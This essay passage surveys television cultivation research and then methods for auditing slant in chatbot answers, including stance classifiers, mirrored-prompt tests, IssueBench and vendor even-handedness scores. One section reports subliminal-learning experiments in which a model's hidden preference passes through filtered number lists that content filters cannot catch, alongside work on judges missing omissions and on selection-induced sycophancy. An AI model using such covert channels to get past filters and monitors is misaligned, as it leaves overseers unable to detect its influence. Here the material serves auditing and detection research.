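Hirsch complained that Gerbner's team classified light and heavy viewers inconsistently. Potter shows how widely the definitions varied across the field. Heavy viewing meant four or more hours a day in a 1986 study and three or more in a 1980 study. In a single 1978 article, Gerbner's team set the line at six hours in one analysis and used the answer "frequently" to a question about crime programmes in another. A 1989 study described people who watched 20 to 55 hours a week as "excessive" viewers, although 20 hours a week is less than three hours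 a day, which would have counted as medium viewing in the 1986 study.

Gerbner's team replied in 1981 that "heavy" and "light" had always been relative terms. Retired people watch more than students, so a fixed number of hours would put nearly everyone in some samples into the same category. That is a reasonable defence of using different definitions for different samples, but it doesn't address Potter's concern that moving the *cut point*, the number of hours at which a viewer becomes heavy or light, can change the result.

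Suppose a survey includes 100 people at each level of daily viewing. The share who give the television answer is 54% among those who watch none, 46% at one hour, 50% at two, 64% at three, 60% at four, 54% at five and 42% at six or more. The table applies three definitions from the studies above to these invented data.

| Light viewers watch | Heavy viewers watch | Light viewers giving the television answer | Heavy viewers giving it | Gap in points |
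|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour or less | 3 hours or more | 50% | 55% | +5 |
| 1 hour or less | 4 hours or more | 50% | 52% | +2 |
| 2 hours or less | 6 hours or more | 50% | 42% | −8 |

The same 700 answers could support cultivation, barely support it, or count against it, because the relationship is curved. If the percentage rose steadily with each hour of viewing, every definition would give a positive gap, though its size would vary.

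Potter found something similar in real data from a study he published in 1991. He divided the same viewers into groups in four ways, and in most cases the average belief did not rise steadily from one group to the next. The data still gave the usual weak positive correlations, so a researcher who looked only at those would have missed the uneven pattern. He recommends measuring viewing hours as a continuous quantity and plotting the whole relationship between hours and belief. Researchers who use groups should show that other cut points give the same result.

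He also hoped that a curved relationship might explain why the correlations are so small, since a straight line fits a curve badly. But none of the simple curves he tried on his own data explained much of the variation in beliefs. The best one for three of the four beliefs was the reciprocal of viewing time, which changes steeply among light viewers and is nearly flat among heavy ones. More elaborate curves would fit better, but a curve with enough bends will fit almost any data, including noise.

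### What were the surveys measuring?

Cultivation researchers relied on people's own reports of how much they watched. Potter found no study that had observed viewing directly. When Robert Hawkins and Suzanne Pingree had people both keep a viewing diary and rate how often they watched each type of programme, the two measures agreed poorly for every type except cartoons, where the correlation was 0.46.

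Random errors in reported viewing would make a real effect look smaller than it is, which helps the defenders of cultivation. Other errors could create a link where none exists. For example, someone who tends to give high numbers may overestimate both their hours of television and the number of violent crimes. Potter reports evidence from a 1988 study that some people do overestimate both.

The beliefs were also hard to measure. As the weekly violence question showed, survey questions often offered two options that matched neither television nor the official statistics. Gerbner's team seemed to think that people would struggle to come up with their own figure. Potter asks how researchers could then be sure that people had an estimate before the interviewer asked for it. He would rather let people name any percentage from 0 to 100.

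Small changes of wording can change what a question measures. In a study by Ogles and Sparks, people rated 16 crimes twice on a ten-point scale, once for how afraid they were of each and once for how likely they thought they were to become a victim of it. On average, the two sets of ratings shared only about 20% of their variance (a correlation of about 0.45). For most of the crimes, the fear ratings gave stronger evidence of cultivation than the likelihood ratings did. Someone can come to feel more afraid of burglary without thinking it more likely, so a study that asks about only one can't settle whether television affects the other.

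Viewers may also take something different from a programme than what the coders counted. Gerbner's coders recorded how often violence occurred, but a regular viewer of police dramas also sees that the police nearly always catch the criminal, and might conclude that the world is fairly safe. For a factual question, such as how many people work in law enforcement, counting characters gives a television answer. For a question about whether people can be trusted, the researcher has to decide what viewers would infer from the whole story, and Potter found that researchers seldom justified that decision. If the researcher picks the wrong television answer, a result that seems to confirm cultivation may count against it.

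### Fearful people may choose what they watch

If people learn about crime from television, the effect should be strongest among those who watch crime dramas. *Life according to television* (Bilandzic and Rössler, 2004) reviewed studies that measured both total viewing and the viewing of particular genres. In seven of the nine studies on crime programmes, people who watched more of these programmes did not hold stronger crime-related beliefs. In six of the nine, those beliefs were more strongly linked to another genre. Among one group of American school students, for example, those who watched more soap operas gave higher estimates of crime, while those who watched more action and adventure gave lower ones.

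Gerbner could answer that television as a whole matters more than any single genre. That would explain weak results for crime dramas, but it is harder to see why soap operas would teach people that crime is common.

Bilandzic and Rössler suggest that beliefs could influence viewing, which researchers call *reverse causation*. Fearful people might choose soap operas because these shows contain less crime. They might choose crime dramas to learn how to cope with their fear, or to enjoy seeing justice done. Or they might stay at home in the evening and watch whatever is on, which would link fear to total viewing rather than to any genre. Controlling for age, income and education does not rule out any of these explanations.

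A *panel study*, which questions the same people repeatedly, can help by showing whether the viewing or the beliefs came first. Gerbner and colleagues followed 349 pupils at a New Jersey school, giving them two questionnaires a year for three years. Repeating the questions made the measure of viewing much more reliable than a single estimate. The team reported that pupils who watched a lot of television became more apprehensive about violence over the following year.

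The same panel also produced evidence of reverse causation. Michael Morgan's *Television and Adolescents' Sex Role Stereotypes* (1982) used it to study traditional views about men and women. Among girls, more viewing predicted more sexist views a year later, even after adjustment for their earlier views. Among boys, viewing did not predict later sexism, but sexist views predicted more viewing later. A survey that questioned the pupils only once could have found a similar correlation in both groups, with a different cause in each.

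Knowing whether the viewing or the belief came first doesn't rule out confounders. A child whose parents become more anxious may first stay indoors and watch more television, and only later become afraid. The panel also came from one school, so it is better evidence that influence can run in both directions than of how common each direction is.

### Comparing years instead of viewers

Another way to avoid these problems is to compare years instead of comparing heavy and light viewers. Jamieson and Romer asked whether Americans became more afraid in years when television drama became more violent. The age, income and education of a country's population change little from one year to the next, so they are unlikely to explain why fear rises in one year and falls in another.

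Jamieson and Romer had coders count violent sequences in 475 hours of popular prime-time dramas shown between 1972 and 2010. The rate fell from 6.5 per hour in 1972 to 1.4 in 1996, then rose to 3.7 by 2010. They compared these rates with answers to a Gallup poll question about whether there was anywhere within a mile of home where people would be afraid to walk alone at night. Gallup did not ask the question every year, so they had 25 yearly observations.

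Television violence and fear had a correlation of 0.47 over these years. But both had fallen and then risen again, and any two series that follow similar long-term curves will correlate even if they are unrelated. Jamieson and Romer therefore fitted a smooth trend to each series and tested whether fear was above its trend in years when television violence was above its own. The correlation between these yearly departures from trend was 0.22, which was not statistically significant.

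A clear link between television violence and fear appeared only when the analysis accounted for the national crime rate and for how many people thought crime in their area was rising. With this adjustment, the share of people who were afraid was about 1 percentage point higher for each extra violent sequence per hour (0.97, 95% confidence interval 0.51 to 1.43). Crime tended to be below its trend in years when television violence was above its trend, so lower crime could have reduced fear in those years and hidden an effect of television.

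That reasoning is plausible, but with only 25 observations, a result that depends on such an adjustment is fragile. Anything else that varied from year to year could also explain the result, and the researchers did not measure how much crime appeared in the news. Because they compared violence and fear within the same year, they could not show which changed first.

The most interesting result went against cultivation theory. The official crime rate predicted whether people thought crime in their area had risen, but television violence did not. Jamieson and Romer suggest that viewers become absorbed in a story and share the characters' fear without treating the story as information about where they live. If so, television drama can change how people feel without changing what they believe about the world. The Gallup question is a limited test of this because it covered only local change over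 the past year. Someone who had always thought crime was far more common than it is could still answer that it hadn't risen.

### Comparing places that got a channel at different times

The strongest evidence that broadcasting changes people comes from *staggered rollouts*, in which a channel reaches some places years before others. Researchers can compare people by where the signal reached instead of by how much television they chose to watch. This works even though, as Gerbner pointed out, hardly anyone was left without television, because places that have other channels but not yet the new one can serve as the comparison.

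The television network Globo spread gradually across Brazil from the mid-1960s. In *Soap Operas and Fertility*, Eliana La Ferrara, Alberto Chong and Suzanne Duryea (2012) examined the main female characters under 50 in 115 of its soap operas. They found that 72% had no children and 21% had one, while Brazilian women in 1970 were having nearly six on average. After the signal reached an area, the chance that a woman there gave birth in a given year fell by about half a percentage point, or roughly 5% of the average. The effect was larger among poorer women. Parents in areas with the signal were also more likely to name their children after soap opera characters, which suggests that the programmes' content mattered, and not just having something to do in the evening.

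Silvio Berlusconi's television network, Mediaset, spread across Italy in the early 1980s, showing almost entirely entertainment. In *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (2019), Ruben Durante, Paolo Pinotti and Andrea Tesei compared towns that could receive Mediaset before 1985 with similar towns that got it later. When Berlusconi first ran for office in 1994, his party's vote share was between 1 and 2 percentage points higher in the towns with early access, and it kept an advantage there through five elections. These are intent-to-treat effects, since some people who could receive Mediaset never watched it.

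Rollout studies can mislead if a network expands first into places that are already changing, such as growing towns where families would have become smaller anyway. Comparing the same area before and after the channel arrives removes lasting differences between places, but not differences in how they were already changing. Researchers look for this problem by checking whether the outcome had begun to change before the channel arrived.

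The two studies also measured births and votes, not beliefs. The Brazilian one comes closer to cultivation, because the researchers counted a pattern in the programmes and behaviour moved towards it. The Italian result seems to have a different cause. People who grew up with Mediaset did worse on tests of cognitive skills as adults and were less involved in civic life, which Durante and colleagues think made them more receptive to Berlusconi's populism. If so, an evaluator could not have predicted this lasting political effect by counting the political messages in Mediaset's programmes.

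### Heavy and light chatbot users

A comparison of heavy and light chatbot users would have most of these problems. People who use a chatbot for hours every day may be lonelier, younger or more likely to work at a computer than people who use it once a week, and any of these could affect what they believe. People who refuse to use one may be as unusual as Hirsch's non-viewers. A company's records would solve the problem of self-reported use, but researchers would still have to decide whether "heavy" means 10 conversations a week or 50, and whether to count conversations, messages or hours. They would also need evidence that users take the same meaning from the answers as the coders do.

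With chatbots, users' fears can also shape the replies, and this problem is hard to remove. Suppose 100 people who worry about crime ask whether it is dangerous to walk home from the station at night, and 100 who don't worry ask for the quickest way home. The model sensibly gives the first group a list of precautions and the second group directions. A researcher who counts the warnings each person received will find that people who received more are more afraid, even if the model has not changed anyone's mind.

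Matching users on age, income and neighbourhood would not remove this link, because worry produces both the prompt and the survey answer. Measuring worry before people start using the chatbot would help, but worry can change afterwards. Someone whose neighbour is burgled in March will ask more about crime in April and be more afraid in May, so the chatbot's warnings will appear in the records before the fear does, even though the burglary led to both.

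Researchers also cannot solve the problem by looking only at users who ask the same question. In the audit of political bias described earlier, models changed their answers when the question seemed to come from a conservative Republican. If a model picks up a user's views from earlier messages and adapts to them, people with different beliefs will receive different answers to the same prompt, and the slant of those answers will correlate with beliefs they already held. To separate the model's influence from the user's, researchers need answers to vary for reasons unrelated to the users, for example by randomly assigning users to different versions of the model.

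## Why does a classifier that judges one output at a time miss the slant?

Randomly assigning users to two versions of a model is only informative if the versions differ in slant, but a per-output classifier may pass nearly every answer from both even when they do. Sometimes this happens because the classifier is inaccurate, but even a perfect one would miss many slants because a single answer often doesn't contain enough information to reveal them.

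### A small shift in the average

Suppose a classifier gives every answer about prison sentences a *stance score*, which measures how far the answer favours or opposes longer sentences. A balanced answer scores 0, and an answer that favours longer sentences scores above 0. One model's scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A filter that flags any score above 2 or below −2 will flag about 0.6 of this model's answers in every 10,000.

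The developer then releases a new version with an average of 0.15 and the same spread. Its answers might mention victims slightly more often and prisoners slightly less. The filter now flags about 1.2 answers in 10,000. The rate has almost doubled, but in a batch of 10,000 answers that could mean one flag instead of none, which might easily be luck.

The average of the same 10,000 answers shows the shift clearly. Its *standard error*, the typical distance between a sample's average and the true one, is the SD divided by the square root of the number of answers, or 0.5 ÷ 100 = 0.005. The shift of 0.15 is therefore 30 standard errors. An auditor who knew the old average would need only 100 answers for the shift to reach 3 standard errors, but would need about 200,000 to be equally sure by counting flags.

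A stricter filter flags more answers from both versions:

| The filter flags scores beyond | Flags per 10,000 answers, old version | Flags per 10,000 answers, new version |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 1.5 | 27 | 40 |
| 1 | 455 | 553 |

At a threshold of 1, the increase is too large to be luck. But someone has to count the flags to notice it, which is already a crude corpus-level audit. The filter also flags hundreds of answers from the balanced version. No threshold solves this, because the two versions' scores overlap almost completely. The best possible rule for guessing which version produced a single score would be right 56% of the time.

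Scores for real answers also vary a lot. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write about 14 topics in 16 languages. For each combination of model, language and topic, they asked for ten passages in favour, ten against and ten neutral, then measured where the neutral passages fell between the two sides. Differences between passages from the same combination, which came from differently worded requests, made up 88% of the variation. A single passage is therefore poor evidence of a model's slant.

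The scores of single passages correlated with human ratings at only 0.31 to 0.37, while the averages for whole topics correlated at 0.51 to 0.77. Even an average of ten passages was unreliable for a single combination of model, language and topic, but the overall pattern across languages and topics was much more reliable.

The figure of 30 standard errors is correct only if the answers are independent. Answers to the same question tend to resemble each other, so each one adds less information. Suppose the 10,000 answers were 100 answers to each of 100 questions, and 12% of the variation came from differences between the questions. The shift would then be about 8 standard errors, which is still far more than chance would explain.

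### What the answers leave out

Averaging stance scores detects a slant only if the slant affects the scores, and an omission may not affect them. The model in the earlier example almost never mentioned that burglary in a city had fallen, but each of its answers could be neutral in tone.

Suppose a balanced model would mention the fall in half of its answers, and the slanted model mentions it in 5%. One answer that omits it is unremarkable, since half of the balanced model's answers would also omit it. But the slanted model would omit it from ten answers in a row about 60% of the time, and the balanced model would do so about once in 1,000 times. The omission is easy to detect across many answers, as long as the auditor knows to look for it.

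Language models, which often serve as the classifiers, are also poor at noticing omissions even when a single text reveals them. In *AbsenceBench* (2025), models had to identify what was missing from a document. They did badly, and worse when there were fewer omissions.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, found the same weakness in clinical note-taking, where it could harm patients. Some doctors use AI tools that listen to a consultation and write the clinical note, and a second model often checks the note against the transcript. The researchers made pairs of notes that differed by one error and tested eight checker designs. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the checkers scored 0.79 to 0.94 at telling which note had something added or altered, but 0.50 to 0.63 when the error was an omission.

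Rewording the instructions didn't solve the problem. Having the checker list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note helped more. The more sensitive of two methods that did this caught 37% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6% of the complete ones. Both methods failed when the note restated the missing fact elsewhere.

Slant by omission is harder to detect than a gap in a clinical note, because a note can be checked against a transcript of the visit and an answer about city life has no equivalent source. A short answer on that subject has to leave out nearly everything, so an omission is evidence of slant only if it recurs across many answers. Someone also has to decide in advance which facts a fair set of answers would mention, and people with different views may disagree about which facts belong.

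### Which topics and examples come up

A model can also give a slanted picture by mentioning some facts and not others. If people ask for an example of a government programme, it could name a real failure every time. Each example would be accurate and relevant, so a classifier would have no grounds for flagging any of them. Someone who asked often would still get the impression that government programmes usually fail.

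There is experimental evidence that selection alone can carry a preference, although it comes from training models, not from studying people's beliefs. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, started with 740,000 existing pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They used other researchers' method to select the 25,000 pairs that best fitted an instruction to flatter and agree with the user. Models trained on those pairs became more sycophantic than models trained on a random selection. Nobody had written or edited the pairs for this purpose, so the increase in sycophancy came from the selection.

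### Comparing mirrored requests

Suppose a model writes an article against a climate policy and ends with a paragraph on the policy's benefits. That paragraph is reasonable on its own, and suggests a slant only if the model's article in favour of the same policy has no paragraph on the drawbacks. A classifier that sees one article at a time can't make that comparison.

Amayuelas and colleagues had a language model compare 12,318 such pairs, and it rated 14.5% uneven. Uneven pairs were most common on gender, immigration and climate change, where only 60% to 75% of pairs were even-handed. In the uneven pairs, the side in favour got more help 11.5 times as often as the side against. The models also hedged more when they argued against a position. They refused to argue against a position 2.86 times as often as they refused to argue for one, though most of those refusals came from three of the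 11 models.

The exact share of uneven pairs is uncertain. Amayuelas and colleagues did not check these ratings against human ones, and another model rated only about 3% of the same pairs as uneven. The rating models agreed more on which topics were worst and which side got more help. As with any slant, whether the unevenness is a fault depends on the baseline, but any test for it has to use paired prompts.

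### One user's history

A corpus-level audit can also miss a slant if the auditor ignores who received which answers. Suppose 1,000 people each ask a model ten questions about quarrels with their partner. Half of the 10,000 answers take the user's side, and half explain how the partner might see it. Everyone may have received five of each, or 500 people may have received only answers that took their side while the other 500 received only answers that explained their partner's view. The individual scores and the overall average would be the same in both cases. An auditor could tell them apart only by grouping the answers by user.

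The order of the answers may matter too. Li and colleagues describe someone who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the person's distress and offers a plausible interpretation. But over many sessions, the assistant learns which explanations the person accepts and offers more of them, until others become harder to consider. A reviewer who sampled one of these replies would see a kind and sensible answer.

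Li and colleagues call their broader argument the *trajectory neglect* thesis. It holds that people underestimate harms that build up over a history of use when safety assessments concentrate on vivid catastrophes, single outputs or identifiable incidents. They give three reasons why gradual harms are harder to see:

- A slow change in someone's confidence or openness leaves nothing as easy to inspect as a dangerous answer.
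- Confounders and reverse causation make it hard to tell whether the assistant caused a change in its user.
- Researchers have to choose an outcome, a baseline and a length of time before they can measure anything, while tests of single outputs have a clear target.

They also argue that accumulated harm is more than a sum of small failures. Repeating a claim may make it seem more credible, and a request may be more persuasive once the user trusts the assistant. A later reply could also correct an earlier mistake. Someone who only added up the replies' scores would miss these effects.

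This is a position paper with no new data. Its warning against inferring long-term safety from acceptable answers doesn't need any, but the argument can't show whether harm of this kind occurs, or how often. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their example as a scenario to investigate.

They also consider the objection that studying long-term use is expensive and could delay useful products. They answer that the amount of evidence required should depend on the product, so a single-task tool would need much less than a personal adviser that people consult every day. Detecting a pattern in someone's history also raises a privacy problem, because it requires keeping and reading that history. A classifier that sees one reply at a time avoids this problem.

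### Estimating how much text is AI-written

A set of texts can contain information that no single text in it does, and peer reviews of research papers are a well-tested example. Some reviewers began using ChatGPT after its release in November 2022, but detectors that judge one text at a time were unreliable. In *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024) estimated the share of AI-written text across reviews without classifying any individual review.

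The researchers first counted how often each adjective appeared in reviews from before ChatGPT and in reviews they had a model write. With these counts, they could estimate how much of a new set of reviews was AI-written. To use invented numbers for a single word, suppose "commendable" appears in 1 of every 1,000 human sentences and 31 of every 1,000 AI sentences. If it appears in 4 of every 1,000 sentences in the new reviews, about 10% of the sentences are AI-written, because 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 31 = 4. But only about 3 of the 100 AI sentences in each 1,000 contain the word, so a detector that checked each sentence for it would miss the other 97.

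The actual method uses all the non-technical adjectives and finds the share of AI text that makes the observed sentences most probable. Liang and colleagues tested it on mixtures with a known share of AI text, and its error was at most 2.4 percentage points. The best of the detectors that judged texts individually was off by as much as 11.2 points.

For ICLR, a large AI conference, the estimate rose from 1.6% of sentences in the last reviews before ChatGPT to 10.6% a year later. It ranged from 6.5% to 16.9% across four AI conferences held after ChatGPT's release, but did not rise significantly for journals in the *Nature* family. Using ChatGPT only to correct spelling and grammar barely affected the estimates. Using it to expand an outline into a full review did affect them, so the results don't show that reviewers had ChatGPT write whole reviews from scratch.

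Like the method Liang and colleagues used, finding a slant in ordinary answers means combining many weak signals. But their task was easier. They had a large collection of reviews certainly written by people, and they could produce as many AI reviews as they liked. Nobody has a collection of answers about crime or family life that everyone accepts as free of slant. They also measured where the text came from, which is simpler than measuring what it favours.

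### Preferences hidden in harmless data

Experiments on *subliminal learning*, which Alex Cloud and colleagues first reported in 2025, are a more extreme case. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, ask it to continue lists of numbers, and discard any reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format. They then train a "student", which starts as a copy of the same model, on the remaining lists. When asked to name its favourite animal, the student often says cats.

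No list mentions an animal, so a filter that looked for a preference for cats would pass them all. How much of the preference a student picks up depends on the training. Feng and colleagues trained students on 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher. A student named cats 3% of the time when they adjusted all of its weights, and 87% of the time when they trained only a low-rank adapter, a very small add-on to the weights. With 500,000 lists, both kinds of training passed on the preference strongly.

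New lists also worked better than repeating old ones. We would expect this if each list carried a tiny part of the signal, but Feng and colleagues' explanation is that more varied data discourages the student from memorising individual lists.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports that the instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction. During training, each list changes the student slightly, and those changes include a small but consistent push in the same direction. When the researchers removed that direction from the teacher's activity while it wrote the lists, students trained on them picked up almost none of the preference. This resembles the stance score example, in which a shift too small to see in one answer was obvious in the average of thousands.

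The effect is real, but researchers disagree about how robust it is, and it can depend on details unrelated to the data. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it was weak when the adapter was too small or too large and disappeared when they trained the whole model. Feng and colleagues attribute the weakness at some adapter sizes to using the same training speed for every size, since the pattern vanished when they tuned the speed for each one. Their results with 500,000 lists also show that an adapter isn't necessary. But Nief and colleagues also found that the preference tended to weaken or disappear when the student's background instructions during testing differed from those during training.

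The study by Hu and colleagues bears most directly on detection. Their method searches for the instruction that would make a whole dataset most probable. They applied it to lists from teacher models that favoured cats, dogs, eagles or owls, and in 18 of 20 runs the instruction it found named the right animal. The method also worked on lists that had not changed the student model. The preference was therefore present in the data whether or not a student learned it, and an auditor could recover it by analysing the lists together.

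Subliminal learning is a poor model of how AI text might influence people. The transfer is strongest when the student and teacher start as the same model, and a person is not a copy of the model whose answers they read. The numbers the student trains on have no meaning that could persuade anyone. A slant in ordinary answers influences people through what the words mean, so readers can notice it and auditors can count how often it appears.

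A variant called *phantom transfer* is closer to ordinary use, because the teacher answers everyday questions. The filtering is also stricter, because a second model looks for even subtle signs of the preference. Feng and colleagues report that later work found slight traces of the preference that the filter had missed, which people and models could often identify by reading the data.

### What scores for single outputs can still do

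Scores for single outputs are still useful, because an auditor can average them. Tsirtsis and colleagues did this when they studied how models edit social media posts. They scored each post from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) before and after the edit. They left out edits that moved a post to the opposite side, since the post's author would be unlikely to publish the edited version. So every remaining edit would pass a check on whether it kept the author's position. The average score still shifted on every topic when Google's Gemma 3 12B did the editing, even though its instructions were to preserve the meaning. Averaging removes a classifier's random errors, but an auditor still has to correct for its consistent ones.

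Some slants are also large enough to show in a handful of answers. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* found clear stance tendencies in most of the six models it tested, even for neutral requests. If a model takes the same side in 80% of its answers, a classifier that recognises stances will detect it almost immediately, and so will many readers.

A clean record is also not a sign of a hidden slant. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) examined a model whose internal activity leaned slightly towards one party, yet its answers to all 84 test prompts were neutral and covered several perspectives. Judging the answers one at a time can't rule out a shift as small as the one in the stance score example. But a lean that never reaches the text isn't a slant in the model's output. The paper also warns that tests which force a model to agree or disagree can make it look slanted when its ordinary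 writing is not, because they leave no room for a balanced answer.

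## How can slant be measured across thousands of outputs?

Auditors have to choose a baseline before they can call a model's outputs slanted. Different baselines can lead to different conclusions, even when everyone agrees about what the model wrote.

### One issue, five baselines

When Röttger and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini for texts about "the ethics of abortion", it almost always wrote something neutral or ambivalent. Suppose each text gave half its space to the case for legal abortion and half to the case against it. The table shows how an auditor might judge those texts.

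| Baseline | Verdict on the neutral texts |
|---|---|
| Official facts | No slant if the figures are right and the choice of figures favours neither side |
| Expert consensus | Slanted against abortion if the texts treat it as an open question whether abortion causes breast cancer, which medical bodies have rejected |
| Public opinion, in a country where 60% favour legal abortion | Slanted against, because the majority's view gets only half the space |
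| The user's own text | Slanted in favour if the user's draft opposed abortion, and against if it supported abortion |
| Equal treatment of mirrored requests | Unknown until someone asks the model to argue for each side |

Some baselines suit particular tasks. Facts and expert consensus work well for claims about the world, but doctors who can say how risky an abortion is have no special authority on whether it is wrong. The user's text is the natural baseline for editing, since someone who asks for better wording hasn't asked for a different opinion. Equal treatment of opposing sides suits requests for arguments. An auditor can also compare a model with an earlier version, though a difference doesn't show which is fair.

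When public opinion is the baseline, the measured slant depends on whose opinion is used. Röttger and colleagues compared models with American voters on 20 issues, using voters' answers from iSideWith, a website where millions of volunteers give their political views. They scored each group of voters by the share in favour minus the share against, and did the same for each model's texts. On legalising same-sex marriage, the models scored between 0.91 and 0.95, which is close to the score for Democratic voters but far from the −0.24 for Republican voters.

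Averaged over the 20 issues, the models' scores were about 0.3 away from Democrats' and 0.8 away from Republicans'. On half of the issues, the models were also more extreme than either party. Democrats were almost evenly divided on the death penalty (−0.04), while the models scored about −0.5. However, a more extreme score doesn't necessarily mean a stronger opinion, because voters could only answer yes or no and the score ignores how strongly a text argues. A model that always wrote mildly critical text would score −1.

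### Mirrored requests

AI companies mostly use the equal-treatment baseline. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of requests, covering 150 topics and nine types of task. One request in a pair might ask for an essay defending the Democrats' healthcare policy, and the other for an essay defending the Republicans'. Another model judges whether the two answers are similarly detailed, engaged and well supported. It also records refusals and whether each answer acknowledges the opposing view.

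In Anthropic's November 2025 test of even-handedness, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, xAI's Grok 4 scored 96%, two of Anthropic's own Claude models scored 95% and 94%, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89%, and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%. The ranking partly depends on the set-up, because Anthropic ran Claude, Grok and Llama with their *system prompts*, the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without any. Claude's system prompt included an instruction to be even-handed.

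Newer Claude models score higher. Anthropic's *Election safeguards update* gives 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models reports 98.3% for Mythos 5.1 without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. The gain came from requests to write funny political stories and to convince the user of a position. In October, Anthropic reported 99% for three more models, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026).

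The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run news site, also tested two of those models on 36 pairs of its own, using a judge from outside Anthropic. The judge found between 34 and 36 of the pairs even-handed. That is consistent with a high score, but 34 out of 36 is compatible with a true rate from about 82% to 98%.

A score near 100% doesn't rule out a small slant, because the grader judges one pair at a time. Like a classifier that judges one answer at a time, it can miss a small difference that recurs across many outputs. Suppose a model's essays for one party are on average 5% longer than its essays for the other, and the difference varies between pairs with an SD of 30%. A 5% gap wouldn't make any single pair look uneven, but across 1,350 pairs the standard error of the average is only about 0.8%, so the gap would be about six standard errors from zero.

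The score also doesn't indicate which party the essays favor. If 5% of the pairs (about 68) are uneven, the same party could get the better essay in all of them or in only half. An auditor looking for slant should record which side did better and by how much, then average those signed differences.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) takes a related approach. It covers 100 topics with five questions each, ranging from an emotionally charged liberal question through a neutral one to an emotionally charged conservative one. A grader looks for five faults:

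- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's political language
- giving political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully than the other when the user hasn't asked for that
- refusing to answer without good reason

The grader gives each answer a score from 0 to 1, where 0 is free of bias. GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than OpenAI's earlier models. The worst scores among the earlier models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity scored above zero, which gives some idea of how strict the grader was. Neutral and mildly slanted questions produced little bias. Charged questions produced more, and charged liberal ones produced the most.

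These questions differ in content as well as slant. On one topic, the neutral question is whether young mothers are happy, while the charged conservative one is why so many young women have been "brainwashed" against having children. Some of the difference between the answers will therefore come from what was asked. The score also treats bias in either direction alike, so a model that flattered liberals and conservatives equally could score badly without leaning towards either.

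### How IssueBench works

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their own prompts, so their tests may not resemble what people type. Röttger and colleagues built IssueBench from 1.77 million opening messages people sent to chatbots. They kept the English ones that might concern politics, used GPT-4 to find the 32,100 that did, and grouped similar ones. After discarding spam and other unsuitable groups, they had 212 issues. They phrased each issue neutrally ("capitalism"), positively ("capitalism being good") and negatively ("capitalism being bad").

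The templates came from requests for help with writing. Four annotators replaced the subject of each request with a blank and removed words that favoured a side, but kept everything else, including spelling mistakes. A user's request for a "positive poeem" about Donald Trump's indictment became "write me a poeem about", followed by the blank. This gave 3,916 different templates, which combine with 212 issues and 3 framings to produce 2,490,576 prompts.

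The experiments used 1,000 of the templates, which still makes 636,000 prompts. Each of eight models answered every prompt five times, or about 3.2 million answers per model. A classifier then put each answer into one of six categories:

| Category | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Only in favour |
| 2 | Mostly in favour, with a brief mention of the other side |
| 3 | Neutral or ambivalent |
| 4 | Mostly against, with a brief mention of the other side |
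| 5 | Only against |
| Refusal | The model declined the request |

To choose a classifier, two of the researchers labelled 500 answers by hand, disagreeing on only 14. They then tried 13 language models, each with eight sets of instructions. Llama 3.1 70B did best, with a *macro F1* score of 0.77 out of 1. A category's F1 score combines the share of its texts that the classifier finds with the share of the classifier's labels for that category that are correct. Macro F1 is the average of these scores, with rare categories counting as much as common ones.

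Most errors confused "only" with "mostly". When the researchers merged those categories, the score rose to 0.88, and the classifier almost never labelled a text in favour as one against. These scores may be slightly too high, since the best of 104 combinations on 500 texts will be partly the result of luck. Llama 3.1 70B was also one of the models tested, so it graded its own answers.

A model had a clear stance on an issue if at least half of its answers fell into one category. All eight models met this threshold on more than 70% of the neutrally worded issues. GPT-4o-mini met it on 180 of the 212, including 69 on which it was consistently neutral. It wrote most negatively about subjects such as domestic violence and the Holocaust, and most positively about subjects on which Americans disagree, such as gender-inclusive language and cutting carbon emissions.

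The rule is easy to understand but can mislead in two ways. If 40% of the answers on an issue are only in favour and another 40% are mostly in favour, no category reaches half, so the model counts as having no clear stance even though 80% of its answers lean the same way. And if 50% are neutral, 45% mostly in favour and 5% mostly against, the issue counts as neutral even though favourable answers outnumber unfavourable ones nine to one. Subtracting the share against from the share in favour, as in the comparison with voters, avoids both problems.

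When asked for a particular stance in the positive and negative framings, GPT-4o-mini consistently wrote in favour of 167 issues and against 197. It often hedged, and on 77 positively framed issues its typical answer mentioned drawbacks the user hadn't asked for. The more one-sidedly positive the model was about an issue by default, the less often it wrote a purely negative text when asked (correlation of −0.65). A default slant can therefore affect even people who tell the model what to argue.

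The eight models were also very similar. They differed most on Chinese politics, where Qwen, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, was more positive than the others about China's political system and more often neutral about the country's internet restrictions. If competing models share a slant, someone who switches between them will still encounter it.

All of these results come from late-2024 models. The 2026 Swedish election study found a newer GPT model neutral on most propositions, but it used different issues and prompts, so it can't show whether the slants IssueBench found have shrunk. An auditor would have to run IssueBench's prompts on current models to find out.

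### Slant in editing

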